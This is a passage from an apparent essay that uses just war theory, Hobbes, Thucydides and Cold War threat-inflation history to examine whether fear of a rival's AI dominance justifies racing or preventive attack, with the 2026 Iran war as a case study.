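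Rubio's argument is odd because the danger to American bases would have come from Iran's response to an attack by America's own ally, and Washington could have tried to prevent that attack. If such a danger justified a first strike, two allies could always create the emergency they needed to justify one.

The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made a more careful case. He said the United States was acting in collective self-defence with Israel, and that this was no new war, because Iran had been committing aggression for decades. This argument does not depend on an imminent attack, but it would also permit war over any long hostility. The Bulwark's *The Iran War Is Not a Just War* argues that if diplomatic tension and past conflict were enough to justify war, they would justify perpetual war almost everywhere. It says a strike would have been pre-emptive if there had been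 evidence of a plot to support another attack like that of 7 October 2023, a dirty bomb about to be used, or a nuclear weapon close to completion and use. Neither the United States nor Israel published such evidence.

The public evidence suggested otherwise. Geo News reports that the IAEA had found no sign of renewed enrichment, and that the Pentagon thought the 2025 strikes had set the programme back by two years. American military intelligence estimated that Iran was about a decade away from having an intercontinental missile. More than a hundred international law experts said in an open letter that the attack violated the UN Charter.

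Walzer judges the two wars differently. In an interview in La Nación's *Es uno de los mayores teóricos sobre las guerras justas del mundo*, he called Israel's attack of June 2025 just because he thought it answered a real threat to Israel's existence, after decades in which Iran had armed Hezbollah and helped Hamas and the Houthis. He said the war of 2026 did not respond to an immediate threat, because of the damage already done, and had no clear end in view. He told Corriere della Sera that prevention was never a good reason for war, and that Russia had also invoked it to invade Ukraine. Ta Nea's *Ενας άδικος πόλεμος* (2026), which reports the Corriere interview, adds that he would now give more space in his book to the difference between pre-emption and prevention.

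Walzer's judgment of 2025 is debatable on his own test. Iran's hostility was plain and its uranium stock was a serious preparation. But it is hard to show that waiting would have greatly increased the risk when inspectors expected to enter the newest plant that day. He seems to answer that Iran was already attacking Israel through others, so the case is more one of defence than of prevention. That argument may justify fighting Hezbollah more easily than bombing an enrichment plant, whose danger lay in the future.

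*Israel must retain the right to strike Iran first* (Michael and Shalom, 2026) goes further than Walzer and defends a right and a duty of preventive action against regimes that declare an intention to destroy Israel. A small country has good reason to weigh such threats heavily. But a declared intention meets only one of Walzer's three conditions, and the other two separate a dangerous enemy from a merely hostile one.

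The bombing of Iranian sites in June 2025 has so far not provided assurance that Iran has no bomb. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of those sites. According to Mediafax, the IAEA said in a confidential report in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and called its lack of information a serious proliferation problem. Metro Vaartha reports that the agency can no longer confirm that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use.

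Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. After an interim agreement in June 2026, the agency's head expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. Iran now wants security guarantees before it allows inspections, and the Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, says it has become necessary to study withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Lebanon24's *طهران تربط التفتيش النووي بضمانات أمنية.. والوكالة الدولية تحذّر* reports.

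American forces struck Iran again in early November while Trump claimed progress in talks (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026). In late November he was still saying that victory would come "whenever I want it to be" (CBS News, *Iran War Updates*). On 1 December he said he no longer wanted any agreement (RMF24, *Trump zmienia zdanie ws. Iranu. „Nie potrzebujemy już żadnego porozumienia”*), and he has put off a decision on further action until after the New Year. The war has killed thousands of people and disrupted the world's oil supply. Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, judges that the United States has won nearly every military engagement but is losing the war.

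The bombing probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and nobody knows what Iran would have done if left alone. But it also left inspectors mostly unable to see a programme that they could partly see before. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear effort similarly became more secret, and more determined, after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

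Miscalculation and bad faith explain part of the Iran case, but political scientists have shown that a shift in power can lead to war even between governments that understand each other perfectly. Fearon set out the reasoning in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War is wasteful, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a rising state may be unable to make that bargain because it cannot credibly promise not to exploit the power it expects to gain, a difficulty known as a commitment problem.

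Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 a year for two years. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 15% chance next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory. Both governments know all of this.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of 200, minus the 10 lost in fighting, which is 110. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 from the rising state this year. Next year, fighting would be worth only 5 to the declining state (15% of 100, minus 10), so the rising state will offer it only 5. Peace is therefore worth at most 105, and the declining state attacks even though its rival was willing to give up the full 100 this year.

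Both states would do better than in a war if the rising state could promise 20 next year and be held to it. The declining state would get 120 instead of the 110 it could expect from a war, and the rising state would get 80 instead of 70. But when next year comes, the rising state will do better by handing over 5 than by handing over 20. Both sides can see this in advance, so the declining state can't rely on the promise.

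Robert Powell generalised the point in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). Large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because concessions made today cannot make up for what the declining state will lose later. A higher cost of war makes attack less attractive. If war cost the declining state 40 instead of 10, attacking now would be worth only 80, so it would accept its decline, which is worth 100. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war enormously, which is one reason to expect that the United States and China would tolerate shifts that might once have led to war.

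A decisive strategic advantage would be the extreme case, since the other side's chance of winning would fall to almost nothing, perhaps within months. Aschenbrenner suggests offering China non-interference once victory is certain, but this is the kind of promise that fails in the example, unless the winner can bind itself beforehand. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could itself help states make binding commitments, but a state would need that help before the shift in power, when the technology may not be ready.

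The commitment problem explains why a state might attack, but it doesn't show that the attack would be right. In the example, the rising state has done nothing wrong, and the declining state attacks because it expects to get less later.

### Does the argument permit racing?

Rules about when to use force don't directly forbid racing, because building a data centre is not an attack. Grotius recommended harmless precautions, and Vattel thought states should respond to a growing power with alliances before considering war. Both would presumably have accepted research, better defences and a protected nuclear deterrent. A state also needs much weaker evidence of a threat to justify arming itself than to justify bombing its neighbour.

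But racing is itself dangerous, because it might end in a loss of control. It can also undermine other countries' security in a way the superpowers once agreed to avoid. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike by favouring weapons that could survive one. Katzke and Futerman point out that an American project that might break China's deterrent would do the opposite. They also quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. Chinese and Russian planners have good reason to find that phrase alarming.

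### Does it permit the rival to attack?

Under the Caroline formula, the answer is clearly no. A data centre under construction does not create an instant and overwhelming necessity, and the rival has plenty of time to deliberate. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on the project "preemptive", but they also say it would have to come before superintelligence existed, so just war theory would ordinarily call it preventive.

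Walzer's test requires that waiting would greatly magnify the risk, and that condition might be met if a rival were about to gain permanent dominance. The intent to injure is much harder to establish. American officials talk about winning, and a few writers want the United States to impose rules on the rest of the world afterwards, but no American government has announced that it will attack or subjugate China. The test also requires active preparation, but Walzer excludes the normal build-up of an arms race unless it breaks an agreed limit, and the two countries have not agreed on any limit for AI. Under his test, then, neither country would have a right to attack the other's AI projects.

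Vattel might be more sympathetic to the frightened state. China could ask for guarantees and treat Trump's statement in September that he would not slow down as a refusal. But China has not offered anything that anyone can check either, so each government could say it had asked for guarantees and been refused. Luban's objection applies fully here, because a rule that allowed one side to attack would also allow the other to.

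An engineer inside one of the buildings, training a commercial model in Texas or Inner Mongolia, has attacked nobody and may not know what a government will do with the result. On McMahan's account, it would be very hard to treat her as liable to be killed.

An American advocate of racing may believe that a Chinese lead would be so terrible that nothing else would matter, but an official in Beijing could believe the same about an American lead. If that belief justifies violence, China would be justified in bombing American data centres. Most American advocates would rightly reject that conclusion, but they then have to accept that fear of a rival's future dominance doesn't justify attacking it. They can still argue for racing, but they can no longer claim that the danger overrides every ordinary restriction, as the fifth premise of their argument requires.

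The conclusion could change with the facts. Suppose one side's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, its government had announced that it would disarm its rivals, and it had refused every inspection. Interference that damaged machines and hurt nobody would be much closer to pre-emption, and McMahan's objection would mostly no longer apply. The two countries are far from that situation, and a government in it would find it very hard to tell.

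### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a policy on something like this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that the prospect of sabotage, covert at first, should deter every state from bidding for a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on how such disputes might escalate, keep large data centres away from cities, and open their projects to some inspection.

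This has a moral advantage over nuclear deterrence because it threatens machines instead of whole cities' populations. It also gives weight to the rival's fears, which advocates of racing rarely do. If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out.

Critics doubt that deterrence through mutual sabotage would work. In "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney stress the differences from nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a bid for monopoly may look like a company training its next model. A state that carried out its threat also could not be sure of stopping the project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the proposal would need changes, including clearer red lines, to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether it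 would bring the stability its designers hoped for.

Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This makes a preventive war less likely, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage, because a government that doesn't take the danger seriously is unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power over it. If governments do come to believe in the danger, they may do so suddenly and late, in the middle of a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a dispute over AI could easily become part of the dispute over Taiwan, which already worries both militaries.

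A threat that nobody carries out wrongs people much less than an attack. But the state has to decide in advance what it will do if the other side ignores the threat, and attacking then would be preventive force against people who have attacked no one. The attack would be easier to justify if the two governments had first agreed on a limit, such as a ceiling on the largest training projects, because the attacker would be responding to a breach and could show others evidence of it. That evidence would have to come from inspection, and inspectors in Iran lost access to the sites as soon as the bombing started.

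## Does fear of being dominated justify seeking to dominate?

Advocates of racing argue that a rival will rule their country unless it achieves AI dominance first, though they seldom say that they want their country to rule others. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this argument its classical form in *Leviathan* (1651).

### Hobbes and the Athenians

In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes asks how people would live without a government. He starts from the premise that they are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. So everyone has some hope of getting what he wants and reason to be afraid. A man who builds a good farm can expect others to unite to take it from him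 and perhaps kill him.

Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way for a frightened man to protect himself is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". He says this is no more than self-preservation requires, because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who would be glad to live quietly within modest bounds would not last long if they only defended themselves.

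Hobbes's argument for anticipation, or mastering others before they can master you, is close to the case for racing if applied to states. Hobbes himself compares kings to gladiators who never take their eyes off each other. But he gives the right of anticipation to everybody, and the result is a war of all against all, which he describes to explain why people need to get out of it. In the next chapter he says each person should give up this right if the others will, and be content with as much freedom against them as he would allow them against himself.

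Hobbes's examples of sensible distrust are modest. A man arms himself before a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests even in his own house. None of these precautions gives him power over his neighbours.

Hobbes's argument also depends on equality, because nobody can dominate for long if the weak can combine against him. A decisive strategic advantage would end that equality between states. Anticipation could then succeed completely, and everyone else would lose the protection that Hobbes thought even the weakest had.

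Athens in the fifth century BC shows what anticipation can lead to. It had led a voluntary alliance of Greek cities against Persia, but over time it forced members who tried to leave to stay and pay tribute. In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that fear, honour and interest drove them to expand their empire, and that once most of their allies hated them, it no longer seemed safe to give it up. In 430 BC the Athenian leader Pericles tells his own citizens more bluntly that their empire is a tyranny, and that "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe".

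Pericles was probably right that giving up the empire would be dangerous for Athens. But the empire had caused much of that danger, and in the same speech he mentions the animosity Athens had earned by ruling others. When Athens lost the war in 404 BC, Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but the Spartans refused. A state that won the AI race, having entered it only for safety, could end up similarly afraid to give up its power because of what others might do to it.

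### Why peaceful states frighten each other

Thucydides thought the real cause of the Peloponnesian War was the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this kind of problem the security dilemma. States with no authority above them fear attack, so they build up their power. This makes their neighbours less safe, so the neighbours do the same, and all of them may end up worse off even though none wanted to attack.

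In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that how bad the dilemma is depends mainly on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. If defence has the advantage and the two postures look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others, for example by building fortresses. If attack has the advantage and the postures look alike, even a state that wants only peace has reason to arm quickly and assume the worst. Jervis also argued that cooperation is likelier when a state would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others.

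AI does badly on most of these tests. The same model can find a flaw in a program for an engineer to repair or for an intruder to use, and a data centre looks much the same whether it is used for attack or defence. If a decisive advantage is possible, the harm from being exploited could be extreme. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about new biological weapons, while others want developers to concentrate on tools that help defenders. Nuclear submarines make the dilemma milder, because a country that can retaliate can survive falling behind.

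The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be sure of another's present or future intentions, so the safest position is to be far stronger than everyone else. Even states that want only to survive will therefore seek hegemony. He thinks that no state can in practice dominate the whole world, mainly because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer a great power. He makes one exception, for a state that could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could give a state that ability. If Aschenbrenner is right, Mearsheimer's theory predicts that great powers will compete for superintelligence as hard as they can.

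Other realists think that a bid for hegemony usually makes a state less safe, because other states unite against it, as they did against Napoleon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries that drop safety rules to win the AI race gain no lasting advantage and create new weaknesses for their adversaries to exploit.

Mearsheimer's theory is also mainly an explanation of what states do. Fear may drive states to seek dominance, and one can sympathise with them, but those they dominate would still have a complaint, just as people trampled by a crowd fleeing a fire do.

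### What is wrong with being at someone's mercy?

The best account of that complaint comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that the modern version of this tradition arose in response to Isaiah Berlin, who divided liberty into negative liberty, the absence of obstacles, and positive liberty, roughly control over one's own life. Republicans thought this division left out an important way of being unfree.

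The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates domination with a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him, but whom the slave has to keep in a good mood. Pettit says the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. By the usual negative standard, which counts only actual interference, the slave would be free. Frank Lovett, an American political theorist, says people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power over them. On his account, domination is worse when the relationship is harder to leave, when the difference in power is greater, and when rules constrain that power less.

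Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the ideal of non-domination to whole countries. He argues that everyone should belong to a people whose members do not dominate each other, and that free peoples should not be dominated by other peoples. These two ideals are connected. If a foreign government can overrule whatever Brazilians decide, their votes give them less control over their own lives, even if it never uses that power.

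This explains why a decisive Chinese advantage would be bad even if Beijing behaved well. But anyone could make the same complaint against any state in that position, so Chinese people and Brazilians would have the same reason to object to a decisive American advantage.

An advocate of racing could answer that she fears conquest and prison camps more than mere dependence. She could then argue that one country's dominance would be worse than another's, but she could no longer claim that a Chinese lead would be intolerable whatever China did with it.

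The republican view also has a problem. The United States could already destroy Brazil with nuclear weapons, yet Brazilians don't seem to live like slaves. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that any large enough group could combine to overpower you, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense.

The best answer is that domination comes in degrees. If the United States attacked Brazil today, it would lose soldiers, trade and allies, and the prospect of those losses protects Brazil even though no law does so reliably. A decisive advantage would remove most of that protection. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. Legislators can accept an independent central bank partly because they can change its mandate, and occasionally do. But a formal right to overrule someone is worth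 little if nobody can use it in practice, and reforming an institution does not help when the power comes from a gap in ability. Something similar would be true of a state whose AI systems no other government could understand or resist.

### The same fear on every side

If a state that reasonably fears domination by a rival may try to dominate that rival first, then China may race to AI dominance too. Chinese officials have plenty of evidence for such a fear. The United States spends more on its armed forces than any other country, its leaders talk about winning, and some of the most influential American writing on AI recommends imposing rules on everyone else. Kritski and Almeida (2026) observe in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that both governments worry that restraint would give the other an advantage.

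About 190 other countries may fear both countries in the race. Indonesia cannot build a competing superintelligence, but the same principle would allow it to obstruct both projects, or to seek nuclear weapons as the cheapest protection available. An American who thinks fear justifies trying to dominate the world can hardly object to Indonesia seeking nuclear weapons.

The principle can permit both countries to race without contradicting itself. Two shipwrecked sailors may both be entitled to swim for a plank that can hold only one of them. An advocate of racing can accept that both countries may race and still hope that hers wins. Hobbes saw people without a government in roughly this way.

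But this position weakens her case considerably. If anyone in China's situation may race, then China's racing is no evidence that its government is wicked. She also can't tell Indonesians that they have a moral duty to support the American side, since in her view Beijing has just as good a right to try. And the sailors endanger only each other, whereas the two governments are putting the rest of the world at risk. Anyone who thinks the United States in particular may seek dominance therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two countries.

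### Would a democracy be a better master?

The most natural difference between the United States and China is that one is a democracy and the other a one-party state. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely on this difference. A good version of the argument starts from how each government treats people who cannot resist it. The Chinese Communist Party has detained Uyghurs in large numbers and dismantled the opposition in Hong Kong. An American president faces elections, courts and a hostile press, and must eventually leave office. If one of these governments must have unchecked power over foreigners, it seems much safer for it to be the one its own citizens can remove.

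Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this moral argument for racing from one about national self-interest. The moral argument is that an American victory would be much better for the whole world, because a democracy would probably leave other countries alone or help them become democratic.

This argument has some merit, but elections protect the people who can vote in them. Britain had competitive elections for much of the time it ruled India, and Indians had no say in who governed Britain. In 427 BC the democratic assembly of Athens voted to kill all the men of the rebel city of Mytilene and enslave the women and children. The next day the citizens regretted this, narrowly voted to reverse the decision and sent a second ship with the new orders, which arrived just in time. They still executed about a thousand prisoners. A tyrant might not have changed his mind, so this is some evidence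 that democracies correct their mistakes. But the people of Mytilene could only wait for the second ship. Eleven years later the Athenians conquered the small island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved everyone else, and they did not reverse that decision.

Foreigners may also judge the two countries differently. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States attacked Iran in 2026 during negotiations. This doesn't show that Chinese dominance would be gentler, since a country may be peaceful abroad only because it is not yet strong enough to be aggressive. But an Indonesian could reasonably be unsure which of the two to prefer.

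Regimes can change, too. Jervis, quoted in E-International Relations, says that a state which is benign today "can turn malign in the future". If a lead were permanent, the world would be relying on every later American government as well as the present one. If the few Americans who controlled superintelligence used it to seize power at home, the checks that made the country seem trustworthy would be gone, and no other country would be strong enough to resist.

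A government that dominates its own citizens has a weak claim to be left alone, but the Chinese people do not lose their own claim because they have a bad government. An American victory might only subject them to domination by a second government.

The difference between the regimes gives people a good reason to prefer American dominance if they have to choose, but it doesn't show that anyone should create a dominant power when there might otherwise be none.

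### Who started it?

In ordinary morality it matters who started a fight. If one man pulls a knife and another grabs his wrist, most people would not blame them equally just because both used force. An advocate of racing can say that China began a bid for dominance and that the United States is racing in self-defence. The advocate can cite the plan the Chinese government published in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

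Beijing can argue that Washington started the race. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the call for a Manhattan Project for AGI came from Washington. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China has joined the race at all, point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has even allowed Nvidia to sell its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is strange for a government that believes the race will decide everything. Either country could be hiding a large project, but that possibility is not good evidence about who started the race.

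The security dilemma also helps explain why such disputes are hard to settle. Each government knows why it is arming, or thinks it does, but sees only the other's preparations, not its reasons. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the political scientist Charles Glaser credits Jervis with showing that states whose goals are fundamentally compatible can still end up in competition and at war. When that happens, the question of who started it may have no answer.

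Even if China did make the first bid for dominance, that would justify the United States in stopping the bid, which is a much smaller aim than acquiring the same power itself. A man attacked with a knife may take it away and keep it until the police arrive. He may not make the attacker his servant, and he certainly may not take charge of everyone else in the street. Other countries would have done nothing to give anyone a reason to dominate them.

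### Is one dominant power inevitable?

The strongest reply is that some state will dominate whatever anyone does. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage within months, no coalition will have time to restore the balance of power, and a country that held back would only be letting a worse state dominate it. If that is true, even a modest preference for democracy could justify racing.

People have made confident predictions of this kind before. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), the American writer James Burnham argued that atomic weapons were leading to a world empire headed by either the United States or the Soviet Union. He wanted the United States to establish it first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb two years later, and neither country ever ruled the world. Superintelligence might be different, but many people in 1947 also thought the atomic bomb was different from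 anything that had come before.

Racing can also make a dominant power more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if both countries race, there is a 60% chance that one of them gains dominance, and that the United States is the winner in two-thirds of those cases. It then has a 40% chance of dominating and a 20% chance of being dominated. If both hold back, suppose the chance that either gains dominance falls to 25%, split equally between them. Each then has a 12.5% chance of being dominated.

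On these numbers, racing more than triples the chance that the United States will dominate, but it also raises the chance that it will be dominated from 12.5% to 20%. An American who wanted only to avoid being dominated would prefer that both sides hold back. Racing would be safer only if the chance of a dominant power under mutual restraint were above 40%. If dominance by one side were certain, racing would reduce the chance of being dominated from one in two to one in three. The argument therefore depends on how close to inevitable a dominant power is.

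One country can't choose mutual restraint by itself, so this comparison doesn't settle what the United States should do if China is certain to race. But it shows that the claim "we have to win to be safe" might be wrong even if the United States is likely to win.

Even if somebody has to hold this power, it need not be one state. Several governments could own the most advanced systems together. That arrangement would be bad in many ways, but it would not put one country at the mercy of another. Anyone who argues that the only choice is between Washington and Beijing has to explain why joint ownership is impossible.

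### What "winning" can mean

The slogan that a country must win the race can refer to three different aims:

- **Not being dominated.** The country can resist or deter anyone who tries to control it.
- **Being able to dominate.** The country could control everyone else if it chose to.
- **Dominating.** The country actually tells others what to do.

Fear of domination is a good reason to want protection from it, and every country can have that protection at the same time. But only one country at a time can have the power to dominate all the others. On Pettit's view, having that power is already domination, so the difference between having it and using it matters less to the people subject to it than to the government that holds it. The difference still matters to them, because people would rather be at risk of conquest than be conquered.

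Hobbes moves from wanting safety to wanting mastery in a single sentence. That inference is sound only if anything less than mastery would leave a person in danger. On AI, Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop, but he wants it to keep pace with China rather than seek mastery. If China develops better drones, for example, he thinks the United States needs drones that can counter them. But he thinks an overwhelming American lead might convince China that its chance to act was running out, which would give it a reason to act while it still could.

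### Ways to avoid being dominated

The simplest alternative to winning is parity, in which neither country is far enough ahead to control the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing an AI race would be much less frightening if it didn't bring a decisive advantage, because the other countries together could resist the winner and might eventually catch up. Pettit has described a similar arrangement between individuals, in which people have enough resources to defend themselves against each other, as "reciprocal power".

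Parity would do less for everyone else. During the Cold War, smaller countries could sometimes play the superpowers off against each other, as Egypt did when it turned to the Soviet Union for help with the Aswan Dam after the United States withdrew its offer in 1956. But the rivalry did not stop the United States from helping to overthrow the government of Guatemala in 1954, or the Soviet Union from crushing the Hungarian revolution in 1956. Parity would also leave two governments building dangerous systems instead of one. It would fail altogether if progress became so fast that a lead of a few weeks was decisive, or if the two sides could not tell whether they were level.

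A state could also try to prevent its rival from gaining a monopoly without seeking one itself. It could protect its nuclear forces and computer networks, and share defensive tools with countries with fewer resources. Threatening to sabotage the rival's project would be a riskier option. To be consistent, a state that adopted this policy would have to accept that its rival could use similar means to stop it from gaining a monopoly.

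Each side would find it hard to believe that the other only wanted to prevent a monopoly. American chip restrictions keep China from pulling ahead, but they would also help if Washington wanted a monopoly. This is Jervis's problem of distinguishing defence from attack. Keeping the technology from rivals also becomes harder as it gets cheaper, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available computers. When many groups can do so, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, which they call the "unilateralist's curse". A balance among many powerful states could therefore end in disaster even if it prevented domination.

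Shared control would deal with both problems. Rendall and colleagues describe some proposals for an international agency to regulate superintelligence and others for a single international project to carry out the most advanced research. If member states had a real say in such a project, no country would be at another's mercy, and there would be no rival project to race against. Poorer countries could have a voice for the first time, though the great powers would probably insist on having the most influence.

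But an international body with superintelligence could dominate people too. Its members would need the power to check what the system is doing and to shut it down, because a vote would be useless without that power. The country hosting the computers might seize them. States would also have to accept inspections far more intrusive than any they accept now, and even then someone might secretly build a competing system.

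Fear might still help to produce such an arrangement. Hobbes listed the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. Kritski and Almeida take a similar idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that fear could warn people away from technologies that threaten human life. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case in which scientific concern led to a ban. But the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

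All of these arrangements are most likely to fail if an intelligence explosion begins before governments have agreed on anything. Parity might last only weeks, preventing a monopoly might require an attack, and there would be no time to set up a joint project. The case for achieving dominance first is strongest in that situation. Even then, fear could justify a country in preventing others from controlling it, but not in controlling a country that was never a threat, such as Indonesia.

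## Have states exaggerated such threats before, and is it happening with AI?

Whether fear of a rival can justify anything depends partly on whether the fear is accurate. Governments have misjudged their rivals' weapons many times, and some of the people who made these mistakes stood to gain from them.

### How people inflate threats

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. The political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. This definition suggests intent. A test based on the claims themselves is more useful, because sincere officials can exaggerate as much as cynical ones and nobody can be sure what officials believe.

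Chaim Kaufmann proposed one in "Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas" (2004), an article about how the Bush administration won support for invading Iraq. He looked for four signs:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- Officials assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
- They accept weak evidence of danger and reject better evidence against it.
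- They argue in a circle, for example by inferring that Saddam Hussein had weapons from his hostile intentions, and his hostile intentions from the weapons.

Assuming the worst on several questions at once can greatly inflate an estimate. Suppose a rival has four to eight missile factories, each makes 10 to 30 missiles a year, and production began one to three years ago. The middle values give 240 missiles, while the highest give 720. None of the high values is absurd, but the rival would have 720 missiles only if all three were correct.

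Secrecy makes threats easier to exaggerate. A government that can't see a rival's weapons has to estimate what the rival could build, and citizens can't check the estimate because their own government keeps the intelligence secret. Analysts also know that missing a real attack would hurt their careers more than warning of one that never comes. Armed services and weapons makers get more money when the threat looks bigger.

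Public debate in a democracy is supposed to expose bad claims. Kaufmann thought it failed over Iraq because the White House controlled which intelligence the public saw and had an authority on foreign policy that its critics lacked. He also blamed the press and the opposition, which did little to challenge the White House, and the fear that followed the attacks of September 2001.

### The German atomic bomb

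German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. The refugee scientists who warned Roosevelt about a German bomb had good reason to worry, and none of Kaufmann's signs of exaggeration fits their warning.

They could not know how little came of the German effort. In June 1942 Heisenberg gave Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, little hope of a bomb during the war, and Speer kept the project small. The United States meanwhile spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people to build one first.

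The US Army sent a unit called the Alsos mission behind the advancing Allied troops to seize German scientists and their papers. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's files in Strasbourg in November 1944 and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The following April, the mission found Germany's main experimental reactor in a cellar in Haigerloch and learned that it had never sustained a chain reaction.

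Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb program, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues stayed because of scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and some feared for their careers.

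### NSC-68

In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, gave Truman a secret paper called NSC-68. They wrote that the Soviet Union had a "new fanatic faith" and wanted to impose its authority on the rest of the world. They expected it to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States grave damage in a surprise attack, and they urged a rapid military build-up.

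Several of their colleagues disagreed. George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, the department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought that its leaders were cautious and cared most about staying in power. Willard Thorp, a department economist, pointed out that the paper's own figures showed the American economy pulling further ahead. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the paper's aim was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials, and that if they made their points "clearer than truth", they were no different from most educators.

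The bomb forecast was close to later estimates, which put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 nuclear weapons in 1954. But the United States then had about 1,700, and most Soviet bombers could have reached American cities only on one-way flights. Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives since 1991 have found no plan to attack the United States in 1954.

Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after which American military spending roughly tripled. A defender of NSC-68 can say that this buildup prevented a Soviet attack. The claim is hard to disprove, because an averted danger and one that never existed look much the same afterwards.

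### The missile gap

In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The Air Force based its forecast on what it thought Soviet factories could produce, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which relays an article in Foreign Policy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans for allowing a "missile gap".

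American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August a satellite returned the first usable photographs from orbit. On 21 September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers that could fire on the United States, and that the number would not rise much in the coming months. The true number seems to have been about four. The Air Force, which operated the American land-based missiles, dissented and estimated about 50. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had long given lower estimates than it did.

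The missile gap was in America's favour. By then the Kennedy administration had sped up its missile programmes, and it eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, who built much of this force as defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

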